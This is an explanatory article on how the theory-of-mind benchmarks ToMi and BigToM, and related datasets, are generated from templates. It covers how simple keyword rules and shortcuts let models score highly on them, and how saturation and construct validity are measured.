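# Benchmark saturation in theory-of-mind evaluation: how ToMi and BigToM became solvable

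## False-belief stories as tests for language models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and other mental states to oneself and others. People use it, for example, when they guess that a friend who missed an announcement will go to the old address. ToMi (2019) and BigToM (2023) are collections of short stories with questions that test part of this ability in language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Most of the questions depend on what a character believes. Researchers generated both collections from templates, and within a few years models scored nearly full marks on large parts of them. Both are based on an experiment that psychologists designed for young children.

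### The Sally–Anne test

In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used two dolls to act out a short scene for children. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble (the belief question). The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. Most three-year-olds point to the box, where the marble is, but most older children answer correctly.

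The experimenter also asks two control questions: where the marble really is (the reality question) and where it was in the beginning (the memory question). With only two containers, a child who guesses will say "basket" half the time. A child who never noticed Anne move the marble will also say "basket", without having worked out anything about Sally. The child who missed the move will get the reality question wrong, and one who has forgotten the start will get the memory question wrong. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) applies the same precaution to machines, because one correct answer does not guarantee that a machine understood what happened in the story.

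Even with control questions, the belief question may just be harder than the other two. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control for this that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of a ball in a basket, Anne moves the ball to a box, and the child has to predict where the ball will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date in the same way as Sally's belief, but the question about it doesn't involve anyone's mind. A child who fails both questions may have trouble with something other than understanding minds. The same problem arises in testing language models, because any story about a false belief is also about who moved what, and when.

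A false-belief question is about a character whose belief no longer matches the facts of the story. The matching true-belief question is about a character whose belief does match, as Sally's would if she had stayed in the room. A test needs both types because anyone who always reports where the marble is will get every true-belief question right, and anyone who always names the first container will get every false-belief question right.

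Questions also differ in order, which *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines as the number of mental-state attributions an answer requires. "Where will Sally look?" is first-order because the answer depends on what Sally believes, and "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is second-order because the answer depends on what Anne thinks Sally believes. In the standard second-order story, from 1985, Mary and John see an ice-cream van in the park, and the driver tells them he will stay all afternoon. Mary goes home. The driver then changes his mind and tells John he is going to the church, but on the way he meets Mary and tells her too. The test question is where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream. The correct answer is the park, because John does not know that Mary has heard about the move. Mary's belief about the van is true, but John's belief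 about her belief is false. Six- and seven-year-olds can answer this question correctly.

### From dolls to generated text

The practice of generating such tests by program came from bAbI, a set of twenty small reading tasks, each meant to check one skill, which Weston, Bordes and colleagues introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). A program simulates people moving between rooms and carrying objects, much as in a text adventure game. It turns commands such as "joe get football" into English sentences, generates a question about where the football is, and takes the answer from the simulation. The tasks used a vocabulary of about 150 words. By 2018, the better models failed only one or two of the twenty tasks, as Nematzadeh and colleagues noted.

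None of those tasks was about beliefs. *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?* (Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths, 2017) added beliefs by writing the Sally–Anne story as a template, a fixed pattern of sentences or variables that a program or a model fills in to produce many test items. For example, the sequence "drop, pick up, exit" can become a story in which Sally drops a ball, picks it up and leaves the room. The program also writes a label for each story. The labels make up the answer key, the list of answers that the dataset counts as correct.

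Generating stories with a program has several advantages. The neural networks of the time learned each task from examples, and Nematzadeh and colleagues could generate 10,000 for training, where a psychologist might write a few dozen by hand. Conditions are also easy to control. Removing the sentence in which Sally leaves the kitchen makes her false belief a true one, with every other word unchanged. Nobody has to judge the answers, because the program records where the marble went and who was in the room.

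Grant and colleagues trained a network on false-belief stories alone, and it did well on the false-belief test but not on the true-belief one. Training on true-belief stories alone gave the reverse. When they trained it on an even mixture of the two, using stories of the same form as the test stories, median accuracy was only about 55% on each test. They concluded that the network was memorising how to answer particular questions, which a test with only false-belief stories would not have revealed.

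When researchers began giving psychologists' tests directly to language models, the case for generated items changed somewhat. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) complained that the hand-written test sets were small, often lacked control conditions, and in several cases only modified the Sally–Anne story, which might have been in the models' training data. They wanted many new items with built-in controls.

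*Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) gave an early warning that the more systematic the text generator, the greater the risk that a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) overstates the ability it is supposed to measure.

ToMi, introduced in a 2019 paper, replaced ToM-bAbI, an earlier generated dataset that a handful of simple rules could solve. BigToM followed in 2023 with 5,000 items, which GPT-4 generated by filling in templates. In their survey, Chen and colleagues treat the two datasets as successive stages, with programs filling the templates first and language models later.

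The first systems tested on ToMi were small networks trained on stories of the same kind. Current language models usually get no such preparation. In zero-shot prompting, the tester asks the question without giving worked examples. In chain-of-thought prompting, the tester asks the model to reason in steps before it answers; newer "reasoning" models are trained to do this without being asked. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on examples of a particular task. Reinforcement learning also changes the model, but by letting it attempt questions and rewarding the attempts that succeed, for instance those whose final answer matches the key. A better prompt doesn't change the model, so any gain in score comes from something the model could already do with help. If the score rises after training on ToMi stories, the gain may come from learned patterns that work only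 on those stories.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the attainable maximum that it no longer separates models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for saturation. The top models' scores must be statistically indistinguishable, and they must be close to the ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, since the models may all be stuck at the same poor level.

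Their index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the error to expect from a test of n questions:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n], and index = exp(−R²)

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 93%. R is then about 0.34 and the index is about 0.89, where 0.7 or higher counts as high saturation. The inner √n is a judgement call that keeps very large test sets from dominating the results. Replacing it with n lowers the index for this test to about 0.03. When Akhtar and colleagues made that change across their 60 benchmarks, the ranking barely moved, but more than four in five benchmarks changed category. The index is therefore better for comparing how saturated benchmarks are than for deciding when a particular one is saturated.

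Under the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks show high or very high saturation. The 14 that use templates did not differ significantly in saturation from the 46 that do not. Although the template group is small, this evidence suggests that templates alone do not saturate a benchmark, so explaining the saturation of ToMi and BigToM requires examining what their particular templates contain.

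The "attainable maximum" in the definition is hard to determine. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, call BigToM saturated and cite scores of 86.33% for Gemini 2.0 and 82.42% for GPT-4o, both since replaced by newer models. Those scores are some way from 100% and differ by about four points. Whether they are near the maximum depends on how many of the questions the models missed have a clear and correct answer in the key.

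### What one score can mean

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of their benchmark's construct validity, the psychologists' term for how strongly a score supports a claim about the underlying ability. A high score on false-belief stories has at least three possible explanations.

Models may have the ability being tested, since, as Akhtar and colleagues stress, scores that bunch near the ceiling of a valid benchmark can simply mean that models have mastered the task. A model that really works out what Sally knows should keep doing so when someone rewords the story, moves it to an office or swaps the marble for a contract.

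Alternatively, the dataset may have a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answers on that dataset without the reasoning it is meant to test. Le and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading people's reactions. Their minimum requirement for a theory-of-mind benchmark is that it should be impossible to solve without information about the other agent. One can check this by writing a rule that ignores the characters and counting how many questions it gets right.

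A model may also pass a false-belief test by recalling answers from its training data. The Sally–Anne story has been in print since 1985, and ToMi's dataset and code are public. New benchmarks can have the same problem, since 38.2% of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that criticism of early claims about theory of mind led to a second generation of tests, with balanced questions that had not been in the training text. Recall is easy to confuse with a shortcut, but testing the model on new stories from the same generator distinguishes them, because only the shortcut still works. Keeping a test set secret therefore protects against recall but not against shortcuts.

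A low score is ambiguous too, as in the photograph problem, because the model may lack an ability other than the one the benchmark is named for. Yi and colleagues distinguish between models that misread the events, models that read them correctly but lose track of where everyone and everything is, and models that get all of that right but still draw the wrong conclusion about what a character believes. Only the last is a failure of theory of mind in the strict sense.

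The other explanation is that the item is unclear or wrongly labelled. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took samples from fifteen well-known benchmarks and checked by hand every question that at least one strong model got "wrong". In one arithmetic problem, you are told that you have 14 bags of cookies and later asked how many bags you have, but the answer key gives 2. Up to 30% of the examples in the reading-comprehension sets, the benchmarks most similar to ToMi and BigToM, had some fault. For most of the fifteen benchmarks, bad items accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. The models still made genuine mistakes after the clean-up, so the label errors had been hiding real weaknesses as well as creating false ones. The counts of faulty items are minimums, because the method cannot find a faulty item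 on which every model agrees with the key.

Wrong labels also make high scores harder to interpret. If one label in ten is wrong, a reader who reasons perfectly scores 90%, and a model that scores 95% must match at least half of the wrong labels. Sound reasoning would not produce those matches, but a shortcut shared with the generator or a memorized answer key could.

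## How ToMi and BigToM generate their stories and answers

Whether a dataset has a shortcut depends on how its creators generated the stories, and both datasets' methods are public. Le and colleagues published ToMi's generator as pseudo-code. Gandhi and colleagues published BigToM's template and the prompt they gave GPT-4 to fill it in.

### ToMi: one program for all three types of story

ToMi's predecessor, ToM-bAbi, had a separate generator for each type of story, and small differences between the generators revealed the type. For instance, a story without the word "exited" was always a true-belief story. For ToMi, Le and colleagues wrote a single randomised program that produces every story, then sorted the stories by type.

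The program starts from a small world of rooms, containers, objects and characters. It picks a main room and a spare one, then an object in the main room, the container that holds it and a second container in the same room. It also picks two characters and randomly assigns them the roles of Sally, who leaves, and Anne, who moves the object. The finished stories use other names. Every story opens with both characters entering the main room and a sentence placing the object in the first container.

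Next, the program chooses at random whether Sally changes location once or twice. If she changes once, Anne moves the object to the second container and Sally leaves the room, in either order. Sally ends up with a false belief if she leaves first. If she changes twice, the program randomly places Anne's move of the object before, between or after Sally's two changes. Sally's first change is always to leave the room, and her second is equally likely to take her back to the main room or into the spare one. If her second change is the last of the three events, Anne leaves just before it half the time. These choices allow twelve sequences of core events, and the object moves exactly once in each.

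While the program builds a story, it keeps a record, which Le and colleagues call an oracle, of where everything is and what each character believes. This record determines whether the story counts as true-belief, false-belief or second-order false-belief. In a second-order story, Sally leaves, Anne moves the object and leaves too, and then Sally comes back and finds the object in its new place. Sally's belief is now true, but Anne did not see her return and thinks Sally still believes the object is in its old place. This is the ice-cream van story in another setting. The story only works if anyone who enters a room can immediately see where everything is. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Perceptions to Beliefs* that ToMi's stories rely on this assumption without stating it.

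Without correction, the program would produce the three story types very unevenly. If the options in each random choice are equally likely, the pseudo-code gives about 13 true-belief stories and 10 false-belief stories for each second-order one. Le and colleagues therefore used rejection sampling. The program generates one story at a time, keeps it only if its type is still short of the target number, and stops when all three types reach the target. Because second-order stories are so rare, it discards about seven stories in eight.

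Only one of the twelve core sequences gives a second-order story (Sally leaves, Anne moves the object, Anne leaves, Sally returns), so balancing the story types makes that sequence a third of the finished dataset. The other two thirds draw on seven sequences for true-belief stories and four for false-belief ones.

Finally, the program adds distractors. A third character may enter one of the two rooms, enter and later leave, or take no part in the action. The program also inserts up to two irrelevant statements, such as "Aiden dislikes the grapefruit". A finished story has five to eleven sentences.

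With the distractors, a character's exit no longer signals a false belief. In one story from Le and colleagues, Aiden leaves before the potato appears, William moves the potato while Aria is in the room, and Aria leaves afterwards. The word "exited" appears twice, but neither William nor Aria has a false belief.

### The potato story

In another of the printed stories, Abigail has the role of Sally, Carter has the role of Anne, and Oliver is the distractor. The last two columns give each character's belief about the potato after each line.

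| Line | Sentence | Part of the generator | Abigail's belief | Carter's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oliver dislikes the kitchen. | Distractor statement | none yet | none yet |
| 2 | Carter entered the porch. | Opening | none yet | none yet |
| 3 | Abigail entered the porch. | Opening | none yet | none yet |
| 4 | The potato is in the green suitcase. | Opening | suitcase | suitcase |
| 5 | Abigail exited the porch. | First change of location | suitcase | suitcase |
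| 6 | Abigail entered the hall. | Second change of location | suitcase | suitcase |
| 7 | Carter moved the potato to the green envelope. | The move | suitcase | envelope |
| 8 | Oliver entered the hall. | Distractor entrance | suitcase | envelope |

(Line 1 departs slightly from the pseudo-code, which allows characters to like or dislike only objects and containers, not rooms.)

ToMi has six questions for every story. For this one they are:

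| Type | Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Where is the potato? | Green envelope | Carter put it there in line 7. |
| Memory | Where was the potato in the beginning? | Green suitcase | Line 4 places it there. |
| First-order | Where will Abigail look for the potato? | Green suitcase | She left before the move. |
| First-order | Where will Carter look for the potato? | Green envelope | He moved it himself. |
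| Second-order | Where does Abigail believe Carter will look for the potato? | Green suitcase | She does not know that he moved it. |
| Second-order | Where does Carter believe Abigail will look for the potato? | Green suitcase | He saw her leave, and she has not come back. |

The program classifies this as a false-belief story, but the question about where Carter will look is a true-belief question. The two second-order questions have the same answer, even though Abigail is wrong about where Carter will look and Carter is right about where she will look.

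"Green suitcase" is the answer to four of the six questions, so a model that always named the first container would score fairly well on this story. In ToM-bAbi, each story came with only one type of question, so it was impossible to check whether a model that answered correctly about Abigail could also locate the potato. Le and colleagues ask all six questions about each story, and their main score, joint accuracy, counts a story as correct only if the model answers all six correctly.

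### BigToM: a causal template

Gandhi and colleagues reprint the potato story in their appendix as an example of what they wanted to improve on. They objected that ToMi's stories are only about where things are, that they often leave unclear what the characters can see, and that a model may fail simply because it loses track of several people and places. *Think Twice* (2023), a prompting paper that uses both datasets, describes BigToM as covering a wider range of tasks in more natural language.

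BigToM's starting point is a causal template, a diagram of what influences what in a story, with slots for the details. What a character perceives shapes her beliefs, and her beliefs and desires together shape what she does. In the example that Gandhi and colleagues use throughout their paper, the main slots contain the following:

| Slot | Content in the barista story |
|---|---|
| Context | Noor is a barista in a busy coffee shop. |
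| Desire | She wants to make a latte for a customer who asked for oat milk. |
| Percept | She fills a pitcher with oat milk. |
| Belief | She believes that the pitcher contains oat milk. |
| Causal event | A coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. |
| Aware or unaware | Noor sees the swap, or she does not see it. |
| Action | She goes back to the fridge for oat milk, or she makes the latte with the milk in the pitcher. |

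GPT-4 filled the slots, using prompts that each contained three finished examples and asked for new stories with uncommon names, different settings and exactly one sentence per slot. The causal event had to change the object "to another extreme state", and its sentence was not supposed to mention the character. The next slot covers whether the character notices the change, with one sentence for each possibility. GPT-4 also wrote the questions, a pair of answers to each, and a random event that changes nothing relevant, such as a musician starting to play.

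Gandhi and colleagues first tried two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both made too many common-sense errors, even when the team split the task into stages and had the model check and revise its output. GPT-4 could do the task in a single pass. About 2–3% of its completions did not follow the template, but these were easy to detect and reject automatically.

A program then assembles the test items from the filled slots. For a true-belief item, it joins the background, the coworker's swap, the sentence in which Noor sees the swap, and a question about her belief. For the matching false-belief item, it substitutes the sentence in which Noor does not see the swap, which changes the correct answer.

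There are three types of question, which differ in what the reader has to infer. Each comes in a true-belief and a false-belief version, with or without the sentence about Noor's initial belief, and with either the causal event or the random event, which makes 24 conditions (3 × 2 × 2 × 2). In a twenty-fifth condition, the story stops before anything changes, and the question is what the character believes at that point. The dataset has 200 filled templates, each describing one situation that appears in slightly different form in all 25 conditions, for a total of 5,000 items. A score on any single condition therefore rests on 200 items. The paper's main results concern the true- and false-belief versions of the three question types.

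### Three questions about the milk

In the forward-belief condition, the reader learns whether Noor saw the swap and has to work out what she believes. Gandhi and colleagues write this as

P(Belief | Percept),

the probability of a belief given what she perceived. If she saw the swap, she believes the pitcher contains almond milk. If she did not, she believes it contains oat milk.

In the forward-action condition, the story is the same but the question is what Noor will do. If she saw the swap she will open the fridge again and reach for the oat milk; otherwise she will make the latte with what is in the pitcher. The expression in the paper is

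Σ_Belief P(Action | Percept, Desire, Belief).

The sum runs over the beliefs Noor might have after the swap, because the story does not state which one she has. (The full formula would also multiply each term by the probability of that belief given what she perceived.) This question takes one more step than the forward belief question, because the reader has to combine the inferred belief with Noor's desire for oat milk.

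The backward-belief condition leaves out the sentence about whether Noor saw the swap and describes her action instead. The reader learns that she opened the fridge again, say, and has to infer what she believes about the pitcher. Here the paper has

Σ_Percept Σ_Belief P(Action | Desire, Percept, Belief).

Taken literally, this is a quantity about the action, which the reader already knows. It is better read as shorthand for the two unknowns that the reader has to consider. The inference itself follows from Bayes' rule:

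P(Belief | Action, Desire) ∝ P(Action | Desire, Belief) × Σ_Percept P(Belief | Percept) P(Percept)

The last factor is the chance that Noor noticed the swap, which the story does not specify. Suppose she would go to the fridge 90% of the time if she believed the pitcher contained almond milk, and 10% of the time if she believed it contained oat milk. If she had a 50% chance of noticing the swap, then finding her at the fridge makes it 90% likely that she knows about it. If she had only a 20% chance of noticing, that figure drops to 69%. The lower chance is plausible because the sentence about the swap describes her as busy with another task, a detail that should not be there under the prompt's instructions. Human participants gave the expected answer to 82% of the true-belief items and 72% of the false-belief items in this condition. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the errors to the unavoidable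 uncertainty about whether the character found out.

GPT-4 both wrote the BigToM items and was tested on them, which could have given it an advantage. Gandhi and colleagues argue that writing a story and answering a question about it are different tasks. GPT-4 fills in every slot when it writes, including what the character noticed and what she then does, whereas a test item omits some of this and the model has to infer it. They also had Claude 2 fill 30 templates, which gave 750 items. GPT-4 scored about 86% on both its own items and Claude 2's. Claude 2 scored 68% on its own items and 71% on GPT-4's. These results show no sign that a model gains much from having written the items, although 30 templates is a small sample.

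### What both generators fix in advance

Both teams had to make many decisions before generating any stories so that they would know the answers in advance. Each of these decisions also lets a short rule replace more of the reasoning.

Each question has only two candidate answers. BigToM lists both, so the guessing rate is 50%, as *TimeToM* (2024), another paper on prompting, notes. ToMi does not need to list them, because the object is only ever in two containers and the answer to each of the six questions is one or the other. A model only has to choose between the situation before the change and the situation after it, rather than work out the content of a belief from nothing. This format also makes scoring exact and lets the authors balance the answers by pairing each BigToM item that has a causal event with one that has the opposite answer.

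Whether the answer is the potato's location before or after the move depends on whether Abigail was on the porch when it moved or came back later. Everything else in the story either helps to settle this or is noise. This design gives researchers close control over conditions, which is what made generated stories attractive.

Huang, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models*, tried to measure how much a reader has to follow. They took 50 problems from each of five datasets, including ToMi but not BigToM, and counted by hand the changes that affect whatever the question is about, such as the potato's position or Abigail's belief about it. They also counted the changes to everything else. Their complexity score is

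complexity = relevant changes + τ × irrelevant changes,

where τ, which they set between 0.05 and 0.2, reflects the smaller effort of noticing that something doesn't matter. ToMi averaged 2.6 relevant and 4.3 irrelevant changes per question, for a complexity of roughly 2.8 to 3.5. Most of the theory-of-mind tasks they knew of required a reader to follow only one to five states. In the potato story, lines 4, 5 and 7 are enough to answer the question about Abigail, and line 6 matters only because it takes her to the hall and not back to the porch.

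ToMi's sentences describe these changes in equally limited ways. A character enters, exits or moves an object, and each verb always has the same effect. Entering puts a character in a room and shows her what is there, exiting takes her out, and moving an object changes its position and the belief of everyone present. Yi and colleagues argue that "fixing a vocabulary and its update rules effectively encodes an algorithm", and that a model can recover the algorithm from the surface of Sally–Anne stories. For example, "Carter moved the potato to the green envelope" explicitly names the person, the object and the destination.

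Following such an algorithm is mostly state tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date record of where people and objects are. Whether that counts as a shortcut is debatable. The oracle that generates ToMi's answer key keeps a separate record of each character's beliefs, and Le and colleagues expected that any set of rules able to solve ToMi would have to take the characters into account. A model that learned the whole procedure would therefore be doing something like belief reasoning, but only for a world with three kinds of event. Its score would be little evidence of how it handles other kinds, such as a character hearing about the potato by phone.

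BigToM's vocabulary is much freer. When Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the 200 templates, it identified 154 kinds of state that could change, from water level to the tuning of an instrument, and 76 causes of change, including monkeys, toddlers and power surges. Yi and colleagues cite BigToM as an example of stories that draw on wider knowledge of the world. The order of the slots is fixed, however. In a forward-belief item, the sentence after the event states whether the character noticed it. The answer is the new state if she did and the old state if she didn't. A model can apply that rule without any knowledge of lattes or pearl diving, as long as it can tell which answer describes the new state.

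Gandhi and colleagues had good reason to include that sentence, because in ToMi the reader has to guess at the characters' perceptual access, meaning what they can see or hear at a given point. Nothing in the potato story guarantees that a person on the porch can tell what is in a closed suitcase. Mistakes about access are easily confused with mistakes about belief. In an earlier test by other researchers, a character reads the label "orange juice" on a transparent bottle of beer, and models often failed to recognize that he would know it was beer. When Gandhi and colleagues added a line saying that the character could see through the bottle, GPT-4 answered correctly, so they concluded that it had misjudged what he could see, not what he would believe. Stating what the character noticed removes this confusion, but it also removes much of the reasoning the model has to do and leaves very little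 in the forward-belief condition.

The rule works less well on other parts of BigToM. It fails on the random-event controls, because Noor can notice a musician without changing her belief about the milk. Forward-action questions require some idea of what a person with a given belief and desire would do, and backward-belief questions omit the decisive sentence. A high score on BigToM therefore means less if it comes from forward-belief questions alone. *TimeToM*, for example, used only those questions, to stay close to the structure of ToMi.

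Finally, both datasets have an omniscient narrator who reports every relevant event truthfully and in order. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark made of conversations, adopts two criteria from psychology for a valid test. The first is that the reader's own view must differ from the character's, since otherwise a right answer about the character might just be the reader's own opinion. An omniscient narrator guarantees this difference by telling the reader about the swap that Noor missed. The second criterion is that no simpler process should be enough to produce the right answer. The narrator makes this harder to meet, because anyone who condenses events into a short narrative has to choose what to mention, and Kim and colleagues warn that these choices leave clues. The clearest example is a sentence stating that a character did not see something, which people are rarely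 told in real life.

Because the narrator's account is complete, a reader can also work out a character's view of events by deleting the sentences that the character didn't perceive. Jung and colleagues labelled each sentence of 600 ToMi story–question pairs with the characters who perceived it. A program did most of the labelling, and they corrected two types of error in its output. With these labels, simple string matching can pick out the sentences that a given character perceived. For Abigail, this removes line 7, which leaves the potato in the suitcase. The false-belief question about her then becomes an ordinary question about where the potato is in a slightly shorter story.

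Le and colleagues did not expect this to work outside their generated stories. They chose artificial stories because a controlled setting allows detailed analysis, which they thought especially useful early in research. In ordinary text, they wrote, a model would also have to work out who "she" refers to, interpret ambiguous words and use common sense. They considered solving ToMi only a prerequisite for a working theory of mind.

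## Simple rules that answer without tracking what anyone knows

Le and colleagues solved ToM-bAbI, ToMi's predecessor, with four rules that depend on a few key words and the order of the sentences, and not on any character's name.

### ToM-bAbI: three stories and four rules

Nematzadeh and colleagues published ToM-bAbI in 2018. In each scene, two characters enter a room that has an object in a container, and one of them moves the object to another container. The scenes follow three patterns, which differ only in who leaves and when:

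| | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens after "The milk is in the fridge" | Anne moves the milk to the pantry. | Sally exits. Anne moves the milk to the pantry. Anne exits. Sally enters. |
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge |
| Where is the milk really? | Pantry | Pantry | Pantry |
| Where will Sally look for the milk? | Pantry | Fridge | Pantry |
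| Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk? | Pantry | Fridge | Fridge |

In Nematzadeh and colleagues' stories, as in ToMi, anyone who enters the room knows where the object is. Without this assumption, the stories would have needed a sentence such as "Sally looks inside the pantry", and a model could have learned to give a fixed answer whenever it appeared. Sentences about characters leaving the room turned out to give away just as much.

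Le and colleagues' rules start from one word in the question:

- **"beginning"**: answer with the first container that the story mentions for the milk.
- **"really"**: answer with the last one.
- **"look"**: if nobody exits after the sentence that places the milk, answer with the last container. Otherwise, answer with the container mentioned most recently before the *last* exit.
- **"think"**: do the same, but use the *first* exit.

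In the second-order story, Sally leaves first and Anne leaves later. The "look" rule finds where the milk was just before Anne left, which is the pantry. The "think" rule finds where it was just before Sally left, which is the fridge. Both answers are correct, but the rules would give the same answers if the question were about somebody who never appears in the story.

The rules score 100% on both versions of the dataset: ToM-easy, which has one scene per story, and ToM, which has several. Adding irrelevant sentences doesn't lower the score, because a sentence like "Phone rang" mentions neither an exit nor the milk. The neural networks of the time were less robust. When Nematzadeh and colleagues inserted random sentences into the ToM test stories, a relation network's accuracy fell from 94% to 77%.

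Two of their experiments suggest that the networks, too, were matching patterns to answers. The first used a memory network, which stores the sentences of a story and gives most weight to those that resemble the question. On ToM-easy, it often failed the question about where Sally will look, which has different answers in the two false-belief patterns. When the researchers changed the answer key to wrongly mark "fridge" as correct in both, median accuracy rose to nearly 100%, so the network learned a consistent wrong answer more easily than the correct ones.

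In the second experiment, which used the longer stories, the best memory network answered only 5.1% of first-order false-belief questions correctly when its memory held 50 sentences. When its memory held ten, it got 97.5%, because ten sentences cover at most two scenes and so contain fewer distractions. A better understanding of Sally's beliefs can hardly explain so large a change, so neither score is informative about theory of mind.

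### The same rules on ToMi

On ToMi, the four rules average 77.5% over all questions, but their joint accuracy, which requires every question about a story to be answered correctly, is only 36.5%. The potato story shows how one wrong answer lowers joint accuracy. Only Abigail leaves, and the potato is in the green suitcase when she does, so the rules give "green suitcase" for every question about beliefs. That answer is right for Abigail and for both second-order questions, but wrong for Carter, who moved the potato himself. The rules therefore get five of the six questions right, but the story does not count towards joint accuracy.

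Any rule that ignores names gives the same answer for both characters. In a false-belief story, the two characters will look in different places, so the rule must get one of them wrong. A third of ToMi's stories are of this type, which limits such a rule to a joint accuracy of about two thirds.

Le and colleagues also trained three networks on the data. Besides the memory network and the relation network, which compares sentences in pairs, they used a recurrent entity network, which updates a record of each person and object as it reads. These are the scores from 2019, in per cent:

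| | ToM-easy | ToM | ToMi, average | ToMi, joint | ToMi first-order, true belief | ToMi first-order, false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rules | 100 | 100 | 77.5 | 36.5 | – | – |
| Memory network | 100 | 90.7 | 77.2 | 44.3 | 85.5 | 12.6 |
| Relation network | 100 | 94.4 | 86.0 | 57.4 | 96.4 | 10.4 |
| Entity network | 100 | 94.9 | 90.6 | 66.8 | 94.3 | 55.0 |

The relation network averaged 86%, but the last column shows that it scored only 10% on false-belief questions, where guessing between the two containers would give 50%. It had mostly learned to say where the object is now. This works well on ToMi because only about a fifth of the first-order questions test false beliefs, judging from the memory network's scores. Always naming the object's current location would therefore get about 80% of first-order questions right. This strategy shows up in joint accuracy but not in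 an average.

### An audit of eight datasets

Le and colleagues found their rules by reading the generator, whereas Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, used a language model to search for rules. They had been training models on Hi-ToM, a dataset with questions up to the fourth order ("Where does A think B thinks C thinks D thinks the pear is?"), and noticed that the trained models did better on the third- and fourth-order questions than on the easier ones. They found a shortcut by checking manually, then searched for others.

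For each dataset, they give a language model a small sample of stories, questions and answers, balanced by question type, order and answer. The model suggests rules that might predict the answers. The researchers turn each rule *h* into a short program that learns nothing, and run it on a separate set *D* of items, each consisting of an input *x* and a correct answer *y*:

A(h) = (1/|D|) Σ 1[h(x) = y]

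This is just the share of items that the rule gets right. It counts as a shortcut if

A(h) − A₀ ≥ 0.2,

where A₀ is the score from guessing at random or from always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. The difference must also be statistically significant (p < 0.05), and they repeat the search three times. On a test with two equally common answers, a rule needs at least 70%.

A second check looks for giveaways in the wording. It takes simple features *Z*, such as the length of an answer option or its overlap with the story, and measures how much each one reveals about whether the option is correct (*Y*):

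I(Z;Y) = Σ p(z,y) log [p(z,y) / (p(z)p(y))]

Dividing this mutual information by the entropy of *Y*, which is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the feature, gives a score from 0 (the feature provides no information about the answer) to 1 (the feature determines the answer). Zhong and colleagues average the scores over all features and flag a dataset if the average is 0.15 or higher.

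Both thresholds can miss shortcuts. A single feature with a score of 0.6 goes unnoticed if four others score zero, since the average is then 0.12. No rule can count as a shortcut on a dataset where one answer is correct more than 80% of the time. Passing the audit also means only that the language model didn't find a good enough rule. Zhong and colleagues estimate that language models find about 80% of simple shortcuts and acknowledge that some may remain undiscovered.

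Four of the eight datasets passed: OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM and MuMA-ToM. The other four did not:

| Dataset | Main rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Give the object's location when the outermost character (A, in the example above) leaves. | 95% overall, 99% on third- and fourth-order questions |
| ExploreToM | Name the only or most prominent room. For containers, name the last one mentioned, or the first if the question is about the beginning. | 91% |
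| FANToM | For "Does X know ...?", answer yes if X's name appears in the conversation excerpt. For factual questions, reject the option that contains "does not provide". | 86% where the rules apply |
| ToMi | If the question contains "really" or "now", name the last container. If it contains "beginning", name the first. | 75% |

These rules are evidence of quite different problems. In FANToM, the option containing the phrase "does not provide" is always wrong, so a model can rule it out from its wording alone. Whether someone's name appears in a conversation is at least a rough sign of whether that person heard the conversation.

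The Hi-ToM result is the most striking because He, Wu and colleagues (2023) had taken precautions in *HI-TOM*. Their stories have five characters and about seven containers on average, and the correct answers are spread fairly evenly from beginning to end, so always choosing the first or last container no longer works. GPT-4 scored only about 59% in 2023.

One of their stories shows why a question with several names can still be easy. Emma moves a pear to a blue suitcase and leaves. Charlotte and Benjamin leave. Aiden moves the pear to a blue crate and leaves, and then Isabella moves it to a red treasure chest and leaves. (In the full story, some of them then make misleading claims about where things are, which I'll set aside.) The question is where Emma thinks Aiden thinks Isabella thinks the pear is, and the answer is the suitcase, because Emma saw nothing after she put it there. Since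 everyone watches until they leave, one at a time, the answer is always where the pear was when the first of the characters named in the question left.

That is close to the rule in the audit, which follows the outermost character. If the question is reversed to ask where Isabella thinks Aiden thinks Emma thinks the pear is, the answer is still the suitcase, because Isabella watched Emma leave, but the audit's rule gives the treasure chest. He and colleagues write that they chose the names in each question at random, in which case the outermost of four characters would be the first to leave only a quarter of the time. That is hard to reconcile with a score of 99%. Either the published questions are less random than the description suggests, or the program that Zhong and colleagues ran was closer to "the first to leave". In both cases, a fourth-order question requires following only one character.

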